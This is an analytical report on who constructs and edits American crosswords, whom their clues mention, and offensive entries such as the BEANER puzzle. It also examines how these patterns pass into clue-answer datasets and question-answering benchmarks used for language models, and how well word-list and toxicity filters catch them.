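- Constructors should see proofs of their puzzles before publication.
- Women and non-binary people should make up at least half of the test solvers.
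- The *Times* should publicly commit to a more diverse editorial staff.

In a written reply that the *Times* sent to Vice, Von Coelln promised proofs for the daily puzzles by the fall, and a larger and more diverse editorial team. He said the paper had already halved the time constructors waited for an answer. Study Hall reported that the *Times* acted quickly on the first demand. Before then, the paper printed rewritten clues without the constructor's approval.

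At the time of the letter, Shortz and the two other editors were all white men. That September the *Times* named Wyna Liu and Tracy Bennett as associate puzzle editors, and in December it announced Everdeen Mason, a Black woman, as editorial director of its games section. According to Study Hall, the *Times* made no similar public commitment on the race of constructors or the content of puzzles.

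The *Times* also set up a Diverse Crossword Constructor Fellowship, which gives three months of guidance from a *Times* editor to people the paper has not yet published. Applications for the fifth round opened in June 2026. PuzzCulture's *Puzzly Mantras in Just Three Words!* listed six editors as mentors: Liu, Bennett, Christina Iverson, Sam Ezersky, Joel Fagliano and Ian Livengood. Half of them are women. The fellowship addresses the shortage of mentors, but it can take only a few people, whereas the *Times* published 244 constructors in 2024.

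Women's share of *Times* puzzles rose in the year the letter appeared, but the letter cannot have caused all of the change. Women already made up 41% of new constructors in 2019, and the pandemic gave many people more time for a hobby. The Fordham Observer reported that women constructed 28% of the puzzles published in the first part of 2020, many of which must have been selected before the letter appeared.

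Shortz still appears to be the crossword editor in 2026. Aspen Public Radio's *Will Shortz*, an undated biography, lists him as the editor. He stepped back in February 2024 because of a stroke and returned to editing with the puzzle of December 30 that year. He now works with a larger team than in 2020, and Bennett handled the puzzle that Wilson described.

### What a byline leaves out

People who count bylines generally infer gender from names, which doesn't work for initials and can misclassify anyone. A commenter on Diary of a Crossword Fiend noted that the gender of some older constructors is unknown. Even recent counts can differ slightly. Ravishly reported that 31 men and six women made their *Times* debut in 2013, whereas XWord Info lists 36 debuts that year, 19% of them (about seven) by women.

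How shared bylines are counted makes a bigger difference. XWord Info counts a puzzle as by a woman if any of its constructors is a woman, so its 2026 list includes one by Michael Lieberman and Rebecca Goldstein. Suppose that 30% of puzzles have at least one woman constructor and that a third of those are by mixed pairs. Giving each mixed pair half credit would lower the figure to 25%. This might explain why Gritzmacher's figure for 2020 is 25% while the one The New Republic took from XWord Info is roughly 30%, although the two figures also cover different periods.

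Editors' rewriting can also make a byline misleading. The Delpy puzzle carried Gorski's name, so a researcher sorting clue–answer pairs by constructor would credit a woman with "What a big mouth might have" and DELTA, even though Shortz made that change. The puzzle dates from the years that Kulshreshtha and colleagues' dataset covers.

This makes it hard to determine whether women and men write different puzzles. Shortz told Ravishly he was not sure anyone could tell them apart. Agard disagreed, pointing to *Women of Letters*, a charity collection of 18 puzzles by women, where he saw themes and clues that he rarely found elsewhere. But those constructors were writing for a different kind of publication, which may have changed what they wrote. In a discussion on Diary of a Crossword Fiend, one participant proposed comparing men's and women's unedited puzzles, but published archives do not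 contain those drafts.

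## Which people and themes crossword clues mention

Readers can count the people a published crossword mentions, even though they cannot tell who thought of each clue. The most careful count is *Who's in the Crossword?* (2020), by McGhee, Goldenberg and Diehm for the data-journalism site The Pudding. They worked out the gender and race of the real people who appeared in five major American crosswords.

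### How the audit worked

The puzzles came from a corpus that the programmer Saul Pwanson had built from more than 30 publications. He took the *New York Times* puzzles from XWord Info, according to Singer-Vine in *S2E5*, an episode of the podcast Data Is Plural. Pwanson and the constructor Ben Tausig had already used the corpus in 2016 to find more than 65 puzzles in *USA Today* and Universal that suspiciously repeated earlier ones from the *Times* and elsewhere. Both outlets dropped the editor they shared, Timothy Parker, as PuzzCulture's *Representation in Crosswords* recounts. A dataset that draws on many newspapers may therefore contain some constructors' choices twice under different names.

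McGhee and colleagues drew puzzles at random and kept only the clue–answer pairs that involved a real, famous individual, excluding families and groups. The name could be in the clue ("A 1969 hit for Neil Diamond", SWEET CAROLINE) or in the answer ("Funny Fey", TINA). They collected 630 such pairs for each of the five crosswords from the first six months of 2020, which gives a margin of error of at most four percentage points at 95% confidence. They also collected at least 670 pairs from the *Times* for each decade since the 1940s.

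They then researched each person and assigned a gender and a race by hand, using US Census categories. They relied on self-identification, ancestry, appearance and context, and dropped anyone they could not classify confidently. For the results on race, they grouped everyone except non-Hispanic white people as "minoritized racial groups". Nonbinary people made up 0.6% of the *USA Today* sample and 0.3% of the Universal sample.

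McGhee and colleagues call the method imperfect, and the figures for race are probably less reliable than those for gender, since appearance is a poor guide to race. They also don't report in their methods note how often the labelers agreed. But random mistakes would make the newspapers look more alike. If labelers got the gender wrong in a share ε of cases at every newspaper, the observed gap between any two newspapers would be only (1 − 2ε) times the true gap.

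Each mention counts separately, so twenty clues about Ava Gardner count twenty times. This is more useful for training data than counting each person once, because a model learns from every clue-answer pair.

### Results for five crosswords

| Crossword, January–June 2020 | Women | Minoritized racial groups |
|---|---|---|
| *Wall Street Journal* | 31% | 24% |
| *Los Angeles Times* | 32% | 25% |
| *New York Times* | 36% | 28% |
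| Universal | 46% | 29% |
| *USA Today* | 72% | 48% |

McGhee and colleagues compared these shares with the US population, which is about half women and about 40% minoritized racial groups. Four crosswords had lower shares of both groups than the population, and *USA Today* had higher shares of both. The comparison suits their purpose, which was to see whether the people in the puzzles resembled the people who might solve them. It suits a test of world knowledge less well, because many people in clues are foreign or long dead. The shortfall of women would probably be smaller if the comparison were with everyone famous enough for a clue, since men held most public positions for most of recorded history.

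Sampling error cannot explain the difference between *USA Today* and the *Times*. If the true share of women were the same at both, the best estimate of it would be the average, p = 54%, and the standard error of the difference would be

SE = √[p(1 − p)(1/630 + 1/630)] ≈ 2.8 percentage points

The observed gap of 36 points is about 13 standard errors. Clues from the same puzzle are not fully independent, since a theme can bring in several related people, but the gap would still be more than six standard errors even if this doubled the standard error. The 20-point gap in race is about seven standard errors.

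Some of the smaller differences may well be noise. The *Times* was five points ahead of the *Wall Street Journal* on women, which is 1.9 standard errors, just under the usual threshold of two. Universal's ten-point lead over the *Times* on women is 3.6 standard errors and probably real, but the two were nearly level on minoritized racial groups.

### Why the same short names return

Crossword answers must have at least three letters, and constructors need many short answers to connect the long ones. Names with common letters, especially vowels, are easy to cross with other words. AVA, for example, has two vowels in three letters, which makes it useful to constructors of any background. McGhee and colleagues therefore expect these names to stay in puzzles.

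Constructors also fill grids with software that suggests answers from a ranked word list. The Henry Ford's *Under Construction*, adapted from a 2023 article by the constructor Natan Last, mentions that some of these lists are for sale. Constructors who use the same list tend to end up with the same names, so the people who compile the lists influence the answers without appearing in any byline. Erica Hsiung Wojcik, a psychology professor, tried to change which names constructors have available by offering a free database. It could lead a constructor to the novelist YAA Gyasi instead of the baseball player Mel OTT or the hockey player Bobby ORR. But replacing OTT with YAA in a finished grid requires changing the crossing words, so the constructor has to think of YAA while filling that corner.

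The need to fit letters into the grid limits which names can be answers, but not which names clues can mention. In the early years of the *Times* puzzle, the people who appeared most often in answers were Tito, Nehru, Rommel, the US Treasury secretary John Wesley Snyder and Lenin. Those who appeared most often in clues were the British writers Shakespeare, Walter Scott, Spenser, Tennyson and Milton. The names in clues are therefore better evidence than the names in answers of what constructors and editors thought solvers knew.

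### Different people for the same answer

McGhee and colleagues demonstrated this freedom with a small puzzle that has ten answers and two complete sets of clues. The people in the first set are all non-Hispanic white, and those in the second all belong to minoritized racial groups. The clue for LAMAR is "Truman's Missouri birthplace" in the first set and "Pulitzer-winning rapper Kendrick" in the second. IRA refers to George Gershwin's brother in the first and the Black stage actor Ira Aldridge in the second.

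Editors at some newspapers were already doing this with AVA. From the 1940s on, the clue almost always referred to Ava Gardner, whose film career ran from 1941 to 1986. By 2020, *USA Today* and Universal often used Ava DuVernay, the director of *Selma*, instead. Hickey wrote in *Michelle McGhee on the crossword puzzle* that DuVernay had overtaken Gardner as the default, but McGhee said in the same interview that the other newspapers still relied on Gardner.

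The change can also bring in a new subject. Editors had used ONT hundreds of times as an abbreviation for the Canadian province of Ontario. In September 2020 *USA Today* printed it with the clue "Taking testosterone, for short", which splits the letters into ON T, a phrase some transgender people use for hormone therapy. Similarly, Kurzman, a sociologist who studied the *Times* puzzle for a 2016 article, found that PITA appeared 51 times with clues about agave fiber before the clue "Mideastern bread" first appeared in 1985.

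POEM shows how much choice there is with an ordinary word. McGhee and colleagues looked at 211 clues for it:

| What the clue for POEM mentions | Clues |
|---|---|
| No person | 129 |
| Non-Hispanic white people | 75 |
| People from minoritized racial groups | 7 |

Among clues for an answer that any poet would have fit, only about 9% of those that mentioned a person mentioned someone from a minoritized racial group. McGhee told Hickey that in 2020 *USA Today* used Sonia Sanchez and Rupi Kaur where other clues had used poets like Walt Whitman. Of 185 clues for MIT, 169 mentioned nobody, 15 mentioned men and one mentioned a woman. For both answers, most clues mentioned nobody, so a crossword maker decides first whether to mention a person and then which one.

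New clues do not always add variety. In 2014 a commenter on the blog Diary of a Crossword Fiend counted ten appearances of MILES and 14 of DAVIS in the *Times* under Will Shortz, none with a clue about the jazz musician Miles Davis. Before Shortz, four of 20 appearances had such a clue. This is one hand-picked musician, and KIND OF BLUE, the title of a Davis album, had appeared twice by then. Still, the count suggests that a change of editor can also remove a reference.

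The Berkeley collection contains almost none of the newer *USA Today* material, because its training pairs stop in 2019 and Erik Agard took over the paper's crossword only in December of that year. A model trained on the collection would have learned to connect ONT mainly with Canada.

### What explains USA Today

Agard told McGhee and colleagues that he tries to balance which people appear in the puzzle, and he credited his diverse team of constructors for the range of ideas. Sid Sivakumar, a constructor, told Study Hall that Agard's new style of cluing also played a part. The editor, the constructors and the aims all changed together, so it is hard to say how much each contributed.

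The number of women constructors alone almost certainly cannot explain the gap. In Matt Gritzmacher's tally for 2020, women and non-binary people made 69% of the puzzles in *USA Today* and 25% of those in the *Times*. Suppose that constructors wrote every clue. Suppose also that women's clues about people named a woman with the same frequency w at both newspapers, and men's clues did so with the same frequency m. The formula for R, the share of these clues that name a woman, then gives

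R(USA Today) − R(Times) = (0.69 − 0.25)·(w − m)

For the result to be 36 points, women would have to name women in about 97% of their clues about people, and men would have to name women in about 16% of theirs, a difference of about 82 points. Editing makes the explanation even less plausible. If editors wrote half the clues at both newspapers and named women equally often at each, the difference between female and male writers would have to be 164 points, which is impossible.

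The tally covers all of 2020 and the audit only half of it, but small errors in the shares would not make the explanation work. Either *USA Today*'s constructors wrote differently from *Times* constructors of the same gender, or Agard's selection and editing accounted for much of the difference. Probably both are true, since an editor who wants different clues will look for people who write them.

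To estimate the effect of the whole change in December 2019, a researcher would need to know what *USA Today* was like before it, and would have to subtract whatever changed at other newspapers over the same period. With the *Times* as the control, the estimate is

D = (USA Today after − USA Today before) − (Times after − Times before)

McGhee and colleagues sampled *USA Today* only in 2020, so their audit has no earlier figure for it. In their *Times* samples, the share of women rose nine points, from 27% in the 2010s to 36% in early 2020. This leaves D = 63 points minus the missing *USA Today* figure. The change would have added 36 points if that figure was 27%, but only 13 if it was 50%.

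Even a good value for D would reflect the combined effects of the new editor, constructors and aims. To separate them, a researcher could compare clues by constructors who published in both newspapers in the same year, under different editors.

### Bylines and content over time

The *Times* offers a longer comparison, since women's share of its bylines has gone down as well as up.

| Period | Puzzles by women | Women among the people mentioned |
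|---|---|---|
| 1942–1969 | About 35% (Shortz's rough estimate) | None among the ten most frequent names from the early years |
| 2010s | 13% to 27% in any year | 27% |
| Early 2020 | 28% | 36% |

Women had a larger share of bylines in the early years than in the 2010s, yet the ten most common names in clues from those early years were all men's. This counts against the idea that constructors' gender determines the content of clues, but the evidence is weak because the ten most common names may not represent the many rarer ones. Constructors in the 2010s could also choose from many more famous women in politics, sport and business.

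The samples for each decade are also too small to detect a modest effect. Women's share of bylines fell from 35% under the two editors before Shortz to 19% in the first two decades under him. If the share of women among the people named were 15 points higher in clues by women than in clues by men, that fall would lower the overall share by only 2.4 points. With 670 clues per decade, a difference between two decades has to be almost five points to be distinguishable from chance. Equal shares of women in two decades would therefore rule out only a large effect of authorship.

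The recent rise is clearer. Between the 2010s and early 2020, women's share of the people mentioned rose by nine points, and the share from minoritized racial groups rose from 20% to 28%. Each increase was about 3.5 standard errors. Shortz was in charge throughout, and the two women who became associate editors arrived only in September 2020. The share of puzzles by women also rose, but even a rise from 13%, its lowest yearly level, to 28% would explain the whole nine-point increase only if women's share of the people mentioned was 60 points higher in puzzles by women than in puzzles by men. Constructors and editors must also have changed what they wrote, perhaps in response to public criticism or because different people were in the news.

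Kurzman found more direct signs of the editors' influence. He searched all 2,092,375 clue–answer pairs that the *Times* published from 1942 to 2015 for foreign words and for places outside the United States. To find the foreign words, he used a dictionary of 2,000 common words in each of French, German, Italian and Spanish, and 1,000 in Latin, removed those that were also English words, and checked the matches by hand. The frequency of both foreign words and foreign places shifted slightly but distinctly with each new editor. A gradual change in American culture would be unlikely to line up with all three changes of editor, though a new editor may also attract different constructors.

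Other changes were slower. The use of French and Latin words rose and then declined, and Spanish overtook both around 2005. Western Europe's share of the foreign places fell only slightly. Kurzman concluded that the puzzle had become more parochial than in his readers' grandparents' day, though he did not count people. A crossword can therefore include more women over the same decades in which it uses fewer foreign words.

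A comparison of women's and men's clues within the *Times* would have to match puzzles by day of the week. Anna Shechtman, quoted in The Billfold, observed that most of the women's puzzles under Shortz had appeared on Mondays and Tuesdays, when the crossword is easiest. Easy puzzles presumably rely on the most familiar names, so women's clues could look more conventional because of the days on which the editor ran them.

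### Counts since 2020

No later count matches the Pudding audit in method. The Associated Press still relied on the audit in August 2024, in *White men disproportionately feature as answers to crossword clues* (Hajela, 2024). Hajela interviewed the audit's lead author, by then called Michelle Pera-McGhee, who said that not knowing something in a puzzle isn't bad in itself, but that the experience should be spread more evenly among solvers.

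*Do You Feel Represented in Crosswords?*, by the word-game tools company WordFinder, is more recent but much weaker. WordFinder picked pairs of celebrities and compared how often each appeared, without reporting how many puzzles it searched. It found Dr. Seuss as an answer 1,950% more often than Judy Blume, partly because SEUSS ends in a double S, which is useful for crossing plurals. Its comparisons within a single answer are better. When CHOPRA appeared, the clue referred to the wellness author Deepak Chopra 89.5% of the time and the actress Priyanka Chopra 10.5%. Clues for GABBY had never referred to the Olympic gymnast Gabby Douglas. But WordFinder chose these examples because they were striking, so they can't be used to estimate an overall rate.

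The website Crossword Solver counted professions instead, searching 6.3 million newspaper clues and answers from 1913 onward, according to Fifteensquared's *The Types of People Most Represented on Crosswords*. Hollywood Entertainment News' *Here’s What You Need to Know to Solve Every NYT Crossword* (2023) reported that film and television accounted for 30.9% of the famous people, music for 20% and literature for 14.5%, while explorers and inventors together made up 0.9%. About half of the people were therefore entertainers. A model that does well on such clues may be good at answering questions about actors and singers but poor at answering questions about the history of technology.

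The *Los Angeles Times* is now the best candidate for a new audit. Women have made at least half of its puzzles every month since mid-April 2022, according to PuzzCulture's *Women of Letters (and Squares and Boxes and Clues and…)*, compared with about a quarter in early 2018. It also has an earlier figure for comparison, which *USA Today* lacks. The 2020 audit found that women were 32% of the people in the *Los Angeles Times*'s clues and answers. Labeling another 630 clues in the same way, and comparing them with a new sample from a newspaper whose constructors had changed less, would show whether the content had changed along with the constructors.

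## Slurs and other offensive entries in the answer key

Evidence on insulting crossword entries comes mostly from public complaints rather than from counts of the people in puzzles, which don't record whether an entry insults them. The best-documented complaints are about the *New York Times* puzzle of January 1, 2019.

### The BEANER puzzle

The clue for 2-Down was "Pitch to the head, informally", and the answer was BEANER, which is also a slur against Mexicans and other Latinos. Will Shortz apologized the same day to any solver who was offended. According to TheWrap (2019), he said that neither he nor his colleague Joel Fagliano had ever heard the slur, and added, "Maybe we live in rarefied circles."

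According to Slate's *The NYT Crossword Puzzle's Use of an Ethnic Slur Says a Lot* (2019), though, Shortz acknowledged that he had come across the slur while researching the puzzle and that Jeff Chen, a constructor who ran XWord Info, had raised it with him before publication. He kept the entry because he believed that "any benign meaning of a word is fair game for a crossword". His precedents were CHINK, as in a chink in one's armor, and GO O.K., which spells a slur against Asian people when run together and had appeared in April 2018 with the clue "Proceed all right". He said he might rethink the rule if enough solvers were bothered. A *Times* spokesperson told TheWrap that the entry was "simply not acceptable" in the paper's crossword.

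Chen did not want to ban every word with an offensive meaning. In a note that Latino Rebels (2019) reprinted, he wrote that a web search for BEANER brought up a page of definitions of the slur, and that the usual baseball term is "bean ball". He took offense at CHINK, which people had used against him, but tolerated it in puzzles because the armor idiom is so common. He also thought BEANER was easy to remove, for example by changing ABEL to AHEM and ANI to ALI.

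PuzzCulture's *Cultural Sensitivity and Crosswords* (2019) quoted a stricter test proposed by the constructor Eric Berlin. An editor should look at the finished grid without the clues and ask what the word calls to mind first. Chen accepts CHINK, but it fails Berlin's test, and BEANER fails both standards. The commentary site Ethics Alarms (2020) argued instead that Shortz had nothing to apologize for because the clue was so far removed from the ethnic meaning.

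The research and Chen's warning had both turned up the problem, so simple ignorance doesn't explain the case. The mistake was in the decision that followed. Shortz's own experience probably did affect that decision, since he said in his explanation that he had never heard the slur. An editor who had been called a beaner would presumably have given the warning more weight.

### ILLEGAL, HOOD and NOOSE

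Shortz had defended an entry in a similar way in February 2012, after writing the clue "One caught by border patrol" for ILLEGAL. He replied that the noun was in the dictionary and in widespread use, and that he had not known it was controversial. But he accepted that it had become offensive, said he did not expect to use it that way again, and noted that ILLEGAL could have many other clues. The Fordham Observer's *Boxed Out* (2020) pointed out that an opinion article had drawn complaints for using the same word a few months earlier.

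In 2015 the *Times* printed HOOD with the clue "Place with homies", and 17 days later THUGS with the clue "Gangsta rap characters". Michael Sharp, who writes the blog *Rex Parker Does the NYT Crossword Puzzle*, complained that Black people appeared in the puzzle mostly through old street slang. Jeffries, in *The NYT crossword is old and kind of racist*, listed similar clues, such as "Homies' homes" for CRIBS. Sharp's complaint is partly about what the puzzle leaves out, which would be hard to see in any single clue.

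The dispute over NOOSE began in April 2020 with the clue "End of a hangman's rope". A solver wrote in a Facebook group for constructors that she was appalled and that the word had been easy to avoid. Some replied that nooses have other uses and that it was unfair to bring up lynching. Study Hall counted 69 appearances of NOOSE under Shortz, about one every five months, including one in 2013 for which Chen wrote the clue "It may be left hanging". Someone who objects to one entry can therefore still use another that offends other people.

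Shortz seems not to have publicly answered the complaints about HOOD or NOOSE, but PuzzCulture's *Too Topical?* quotes his general view, which would cover both. He thought a word was probably acceptable if it appeared in the *Times* or in "cultured society in general", even if it was slightly unpleasant, and he wanted to ban only the very worst words. The crossword sometimes fell short of even this standard. Jeffries found the clue "Oriental royal" for RAJAH after the newspaper's 1999 style guide had banned "Oriental" for describing people.

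### What extraction removes

When researchers turn the 2019 puzzle into question-answering data, they keep the clue "Pitch to the head, informally" and the answer BEANER. They leave out the date, Chen's warning, the complaints and the apology, so the slur appears only as the correct answer. The puzzle ran just too late to be in Kulshreshtha and colleagues' data, but the Berkeley training set very likely contains the pair. Wallace and colleagues' validation set, taken from 2020 puzzles, should include the hangman's NOOSE.

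Under exact match, a model gets no credit if it declines to give the slur, or if it answers BEANBALL. One such pair in the Berkeley test set of 21,300 would lower a model's score by only about 0.005 percentage points. The effect is larger when researchers count only perfectly solved puzzles, as Wallace and colleagues did for their main measure. Failing one of their 234 *Times* test puzzles lowers the score by 0.43 points. Even that would probably not lead a developer to change a model, so the more serious concern is what models learn from such pairs in training.

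Extraction can even turn a phrase such as GO O.K. into a slur. Crossword grids have no spaces, so this answer is extracted as a single four-letter string. Wallace and colleagues trained a separate model to put spaces back into answers, and the stored answer is a slur if that model failed to split the string correctly. They then removed the spaces from their system's predictions, so the correct final output spells the slur either way.

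Saha and colleagues also released 12,000 *Times* pairs without their grids, which belong to the newspaper. They did publish the dates of the 100 complete puzzles they tested, so subscribers can look up those puzzles and see the original context.

### Offense in the clue or the context

BEANER is a slur that was given an innocent clue, but a clue can also be demeaning when the answer is an ordinary word. Shortz expressed regret for cluing MEN as "Exasperated comment from a feminist". In 2013 a puzzle syndicate apologized for cluing JEW as "Shylock", Shakespeare's Jewish moneylender, according to PuzzCulture's *Tone-Deaf Cluing?* A 2016 *Times* puzzle clued HAREM as "Decidedly non-feminist women's group".

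Demeaning clues may well be worse training material than the BEANER pair. The Fordham Observer quoted the journalist Ruth Graham as saying that crosswords "deal in authoritative definitions", and a model trained on clue–answer pairs learns to match each clue with its answer. It would learn a baseball term from the BEANER pair, although it would also learn to produce the word. A model trained on "Shylock" would learn to connect a hostile caricature with Jews in general.

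Some clue-answer pairs offend only because of when or where they appeared. In June 2020, as police were suppressing Black Lives Matter protests, the *Times* ran TASE with the clue "Stun, in a way". Study Hall counted it as the word's 32nd appearance under Shortz. Snopes described another puzzle, published on the first day of Hanukkah, whose grid somewhat resembled a swastika. The *Times* said that many open grids have a similar spiral pattern because of symmetry rules. Extracting the pairs from the puzzles removes the source of offense in both cases, so losing the context does not always make the data worse.

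### Why a word list is not enough

The obvious remedy is to delete every pair that contains a word from a list of slurs. These examples show how such a list would work:

| Clue | Answer | Source of the offense | Effect of a slur list |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Pitch to the head, informally" | BEANER | The answer | Deletes the pair |
| A clue about a gap in armor | CHINK | The answer's other meaning | Deletes a common idiom |
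| "Proceed all right" | GO O.K. | The missing space | Depends on how the dataset stores spaces |
| "One caught by border patrol" | ILLEGAL | The clue | Keeps the pair |
| "Exasperated comment from a feminist" | MEN | The clue | Keeps the pair |
| "Stun, in a way" | TASE | The date | Keeps the pair |

Adding JEW to the list would catch the "Shylock" clue, but it would also delete every respectful clue for the same answer.

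Word lists suit Scrabble better than crosswords, because Scrabble words have no clues. Mattel, which owns the game outside North America, removed 400 words from the official list. Darryl Francis, an author who had overseen Scrabble word lists, objected that words become slurs only through derogatory use. His argument resembles Shortz's rule but is stronger for crosswords, where the clue specifies how the word is used.

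Developers have used word lists to filter huge amounts of web text. Dodge, Sap and colleagues (2021), in *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora*, examined C4, a large training collection whose makers had deleted any page containing a word from a blocklist. The list was meant to keep search engines from suggesting rude words, and it includes "sex". Dodge and colleagues used a statistical model to estimate each page's dialect from its vocabulary. The blocklist had removed 42% of the pages in African American English and 32% of those in Hispanic-aligned English, but only 6.2% of those in white-aligned English. The rates for crosswords could be quite different, since a clue has only a few words and a long web page is more likely to contain a listed one.

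Filters that select for quality can also favor certain writers. *Who's in and who's out?* (2024) cites a study by Gururangan and colleagues, who found that the filter used for GPT-3 was more likely to rate writing as high quality if it came from larger, wealthier and urban schools.

Other audits have looked at whom the deleted text mentions, not who wrote it. In *What Are They Filtering Out?*, Stranisci and Hardmeier (2025) applied seven filters to web samples that each contained about 128,000 mentions of identifiable people. The C4 blocklist removed 4.2% of mentions of Western women and 2.3% of mentions of Western men. Among people with origins in formerly colonized countries or minorities, it removed 3% of mentions of women and 1.6% of mentions of men. Part of the gap reflects subject matter, since the women removed most often were pornographic actors. But some matches were plainly harmless.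 One of the most frequent matches for a second list, meant to catch hate speech, was "married to", a phrase that could easily appear in a crossword clue.

Stranisci and Hardmeier also tested a filter that kept pages resembling Wikipedia. It removed more mentions of men than of women but kept about nine tenths of the sentences that the other filters had flagged as harmful. Choosing respectable sources is therefore a poor substitute for checking the content, as the *Times* puzzles also suggest.

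### Newer filters

*Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues, 2026) compared four training-data filters with three guardrails, models that screen text while a system is in use. Among sentences that at least one filter had flagged, the C4 blocklist matched 76.8% of those mentioning transgender people and 48.5% of those mentioning cisgender people. The hate-speech list matched slightly fewer of the sentences mentioning transgender people (3.5%) than of those mentioning cisgender people (5.7%). These percentages cover only flagged sentences, so they do not give the chance that a filter would remove an ordinary sentence about a transgender person.

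Two linguistics students read 500 of the sentences and would have kept 88.5% of what the filters flagged and 91.3% of what the guardrails flagged. Stranisci and colleagues had deliberately picked many sentences on which the systems disagreed, so these shares are probably higher than they would be in a random sample. One guardrail also flagged as toxic or demeaning 2,948 sentences that all four filters had passed, but many of those may have been harmless, given how often the students overruled the guardrails.

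Some recent systems use a toxicity score instead of a list. *Apertus* (2025), a language model project, deleted the highest-scoring 5% of documents in each of nine languages. The same quota would delete 320,000 pairs from the Berkeley training set, however many were offensive. *CuratorKIT* (2026), a tool for preparing training data, accepts text with a low toxicity score, rejects text with a high one and can send the cases in between to a language model for a second check. This should help with words like CHINK, but not with the clue "Exasperated comment from a feminist" if the first classifier scored it as harmless, because the clue would never reach the second model.

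Even an accurate filter would mostly delete innocent pairs if offensive ones are rare. Let r be the share of pairs that are offensive, t the share of those that the filter catches, and f the share of innocent pairs that it wrongly flags. The share of flagged pairs that are really offensive is

r·t / [r·t + (1 − r)·f]

If one in 10,000 of the 6.4 million Berkeley training pairs is offensive, the set contains 640 offensive pairs. A filter that catches half of them and wrongly flags 0.5% of the rest would delete 320 offensive pairs and about 32,000 inoffensive ones, so only about 1% of its deletions would be correct.

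Human reviewers can annotate an offensive entry rather than simply keep or delete it. *CulturalRiddles* (2026), a benchmark of riddles written by members of many communities, removed eight riddles after a content review and attached content notes to 56 others. A similar note on the BEANER pair could restore some of the history lost in extraction, and researchers could exclude the pair from scoring.

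### How common offensive entries are

Nobody appears to have published the rate of offensive entries in a released crossword dataset. Wallace and colleagues give no count in their ethics statement. Rozner, Potts and Mahowald (2021), in *Decrypting Cryptic Crosswords*, cleaned an American collection down to 2,464,951 clue-answer pairs, but the rules they list filter by form, for example by removing fill-in-the-blank clues and likely abbreviations.

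The disputes show that offensive entries can get through an editing process with ten test solvers. Complaints do not measure how often this happens, because they depend on who is paying attention. Slate attributed much of the grumbling about the *Times* to its status as the gold standard, so a smaller newspaper could print worse entries and draw fewer complaints. A list of *Times* incidents is therefore not evidence that its editors did worse than others.

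Researchers could count the answers that are also slurs with a search like the one for foreign words described in *What Crossword History Tells Us About the Language We Use* (Kurzman, 2016). *An Ethical Highlighter for People-Centric Dataset Creation* (2020) reports that in ImageNet, a large image collection, 1,593 of the 2,832 categories for people (56%) were potentially offensive. ImageNet's makers had taken the labels from WordNet, an existing database of words, much as crossword researchers take their answers from newspapers.

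Demeaning clues would be harder to count, since someone has to read them. If a share r of pairs is offensive, the chance that a random sample of n pairs contains none is

(1 − r)ⁿ

If one pair in 10,000 were offensive, a sample of 3,000 pairs would contain none about 74% of the time. Readers would need to check about 30,000 pairs to have a 95% chance of finding at least one. They would also have to agree on a definition, since the answer CHINK would always count as offensive under Berlin's test but never under Shortz's rule.

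## Who made the most used benchmarks and what their questions mention

Most question-answering benchmarks list no authors, so readers have to rely on the papers that introduced them to learn who made them. *Social Bias in Popular Question-Answering Benchmarks* (Kraft, Simon and Schimmler, 2025) reviews 30 of these papers and counts the people, religions and places mentioned in 20 of the datasets.

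### Choosing and reading the papers

In September 2024, Kraft and colleagues selected the 20 most cited question-answering and reading-comprehension benchmarks with active leaderboards on Papers with Code, a site that catalogued machine-learning datasets. They then added the ten other benchmarks that appeared most often in reports on 40 language models. Half of these models were the top-ranked on Chatbot Arena, where users vote on answers, and half were the most liked on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models.

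Eleven of the 30 benchmarks test knowledge of encyclopedic facts, seven test common sense, and nine test school or academic subjects. The other three combine text with images. Kraft and colleagues acknowledge that newer benchmarks would now qualify, so the list reflects what developers used up to 2024.

Kraft read every paper, drew up a list of things to look for, and turned it into a questionnaire after a workshop with colleagues. She then filled it in for all 30 papers, and one of 12 outside readers, mostly doctoral students, filled it in for each paper as well. The team measured agreement on the yes-or-no questions with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance:

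κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the share of questions on which the two readers agreed, and p_e is the share on which they would have agreed by chance. Kappa was 0.78, which would mean the readers agreed on 89% of the questions if p_e were 50%.

Some of the disagreements were about what counts as bias. The outside readers thought four papers had analyzed social bias or toxicity, but some of these had dealt with a different kind of bias. OK-VQA, for example, balanced its answers so that a model could not do well by always guessing "winter" when asked about the season. The published results use Kraft's own readings.

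### Few records of the makers

People wrote the questions for 20 of the 30 benchmarks, and they wrote or checked some part of 29. Half of the benchmarks used crowdworkers from Amazon Mechanical Turk. Kraft and colleagues found no demographic information about the annotators in 17 of the 29 papers.

| Information about annotators | Papers (of 29) |
|---|---|
| None | 17 |
| Area of expertise | 5 |
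| Education | 3 |
| Country of recruitment | 3 |
| Country of origin | 1 |
| Age, gender or ethnicity | 0 |

Kraft and colleagues say that neither reader found age, gender or ethnicity in any paper, although their appendix shows that an outside reader recorded age for one. Four papers mentioned a country or region (those for SQuAD, DROP, OpenBookQA and MATH), and it was always the United States, Canada or North America. Half of the 30 papers had no criteria for choosing annotators. The most common criterion in the rest was performance on the task.

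More is known about the researchers, because papers list their employers. Thirteen of the 30 papers had an author from the Allen Institute for AI, a nonprofit laboratory in Seattle, and eight had one from the University of Washington, also in Seattle. Kraft and colleagues do not report how many papers had authors from both, so the total with an author from either institution is between 13 and 21. Researchers choose the source texts, write the instructions and decide which questions to discard, so a small research community strongly influenced what models were tested on.

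These researchers most often wanted a harder test (16 papers), a new task (10) or more realistic questions (9), and none set out to represent social groups better. Two thirds of the papers used the word "diverse" or "diversity", but they applied it to things like topics, question types and vocabulary, never to demographics. No paper included a toxicity measure, so an entry like BEANER could have gone unnoticed in any of these datasets.

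Only three benchmarks came with a clear statement about social bias. The makers of WinoGrande, a test of common sense, ran a gender-bias check on models trained with their data. According to QuAC's documentation, its data may skew toward famous men. The makers of GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, said they had not tried to avoid bias and that their writers tended to use masculine pronouns for scientists.

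All but one of the benchmarks were entirely in English, though only 12 papers mentioned the language. The exception, XQuAD, consists of translations from the English SQuAD, so even its Hindi and Thai questions were originally written for English speakers.

### Linking names to Wikidata

To find out whom the questions mention, Kraft and colleagues used Wikidata, a public database closely tied to Wikipedia. Some datasets already identify the relevant Wikipedia article. In BoolQ, for instance, a question about whether "the Queen" had siblings comes with a reference to the article on Elizabeth II. For such datasets, the team could look up each subject's gender, occupation, religion and location directly.

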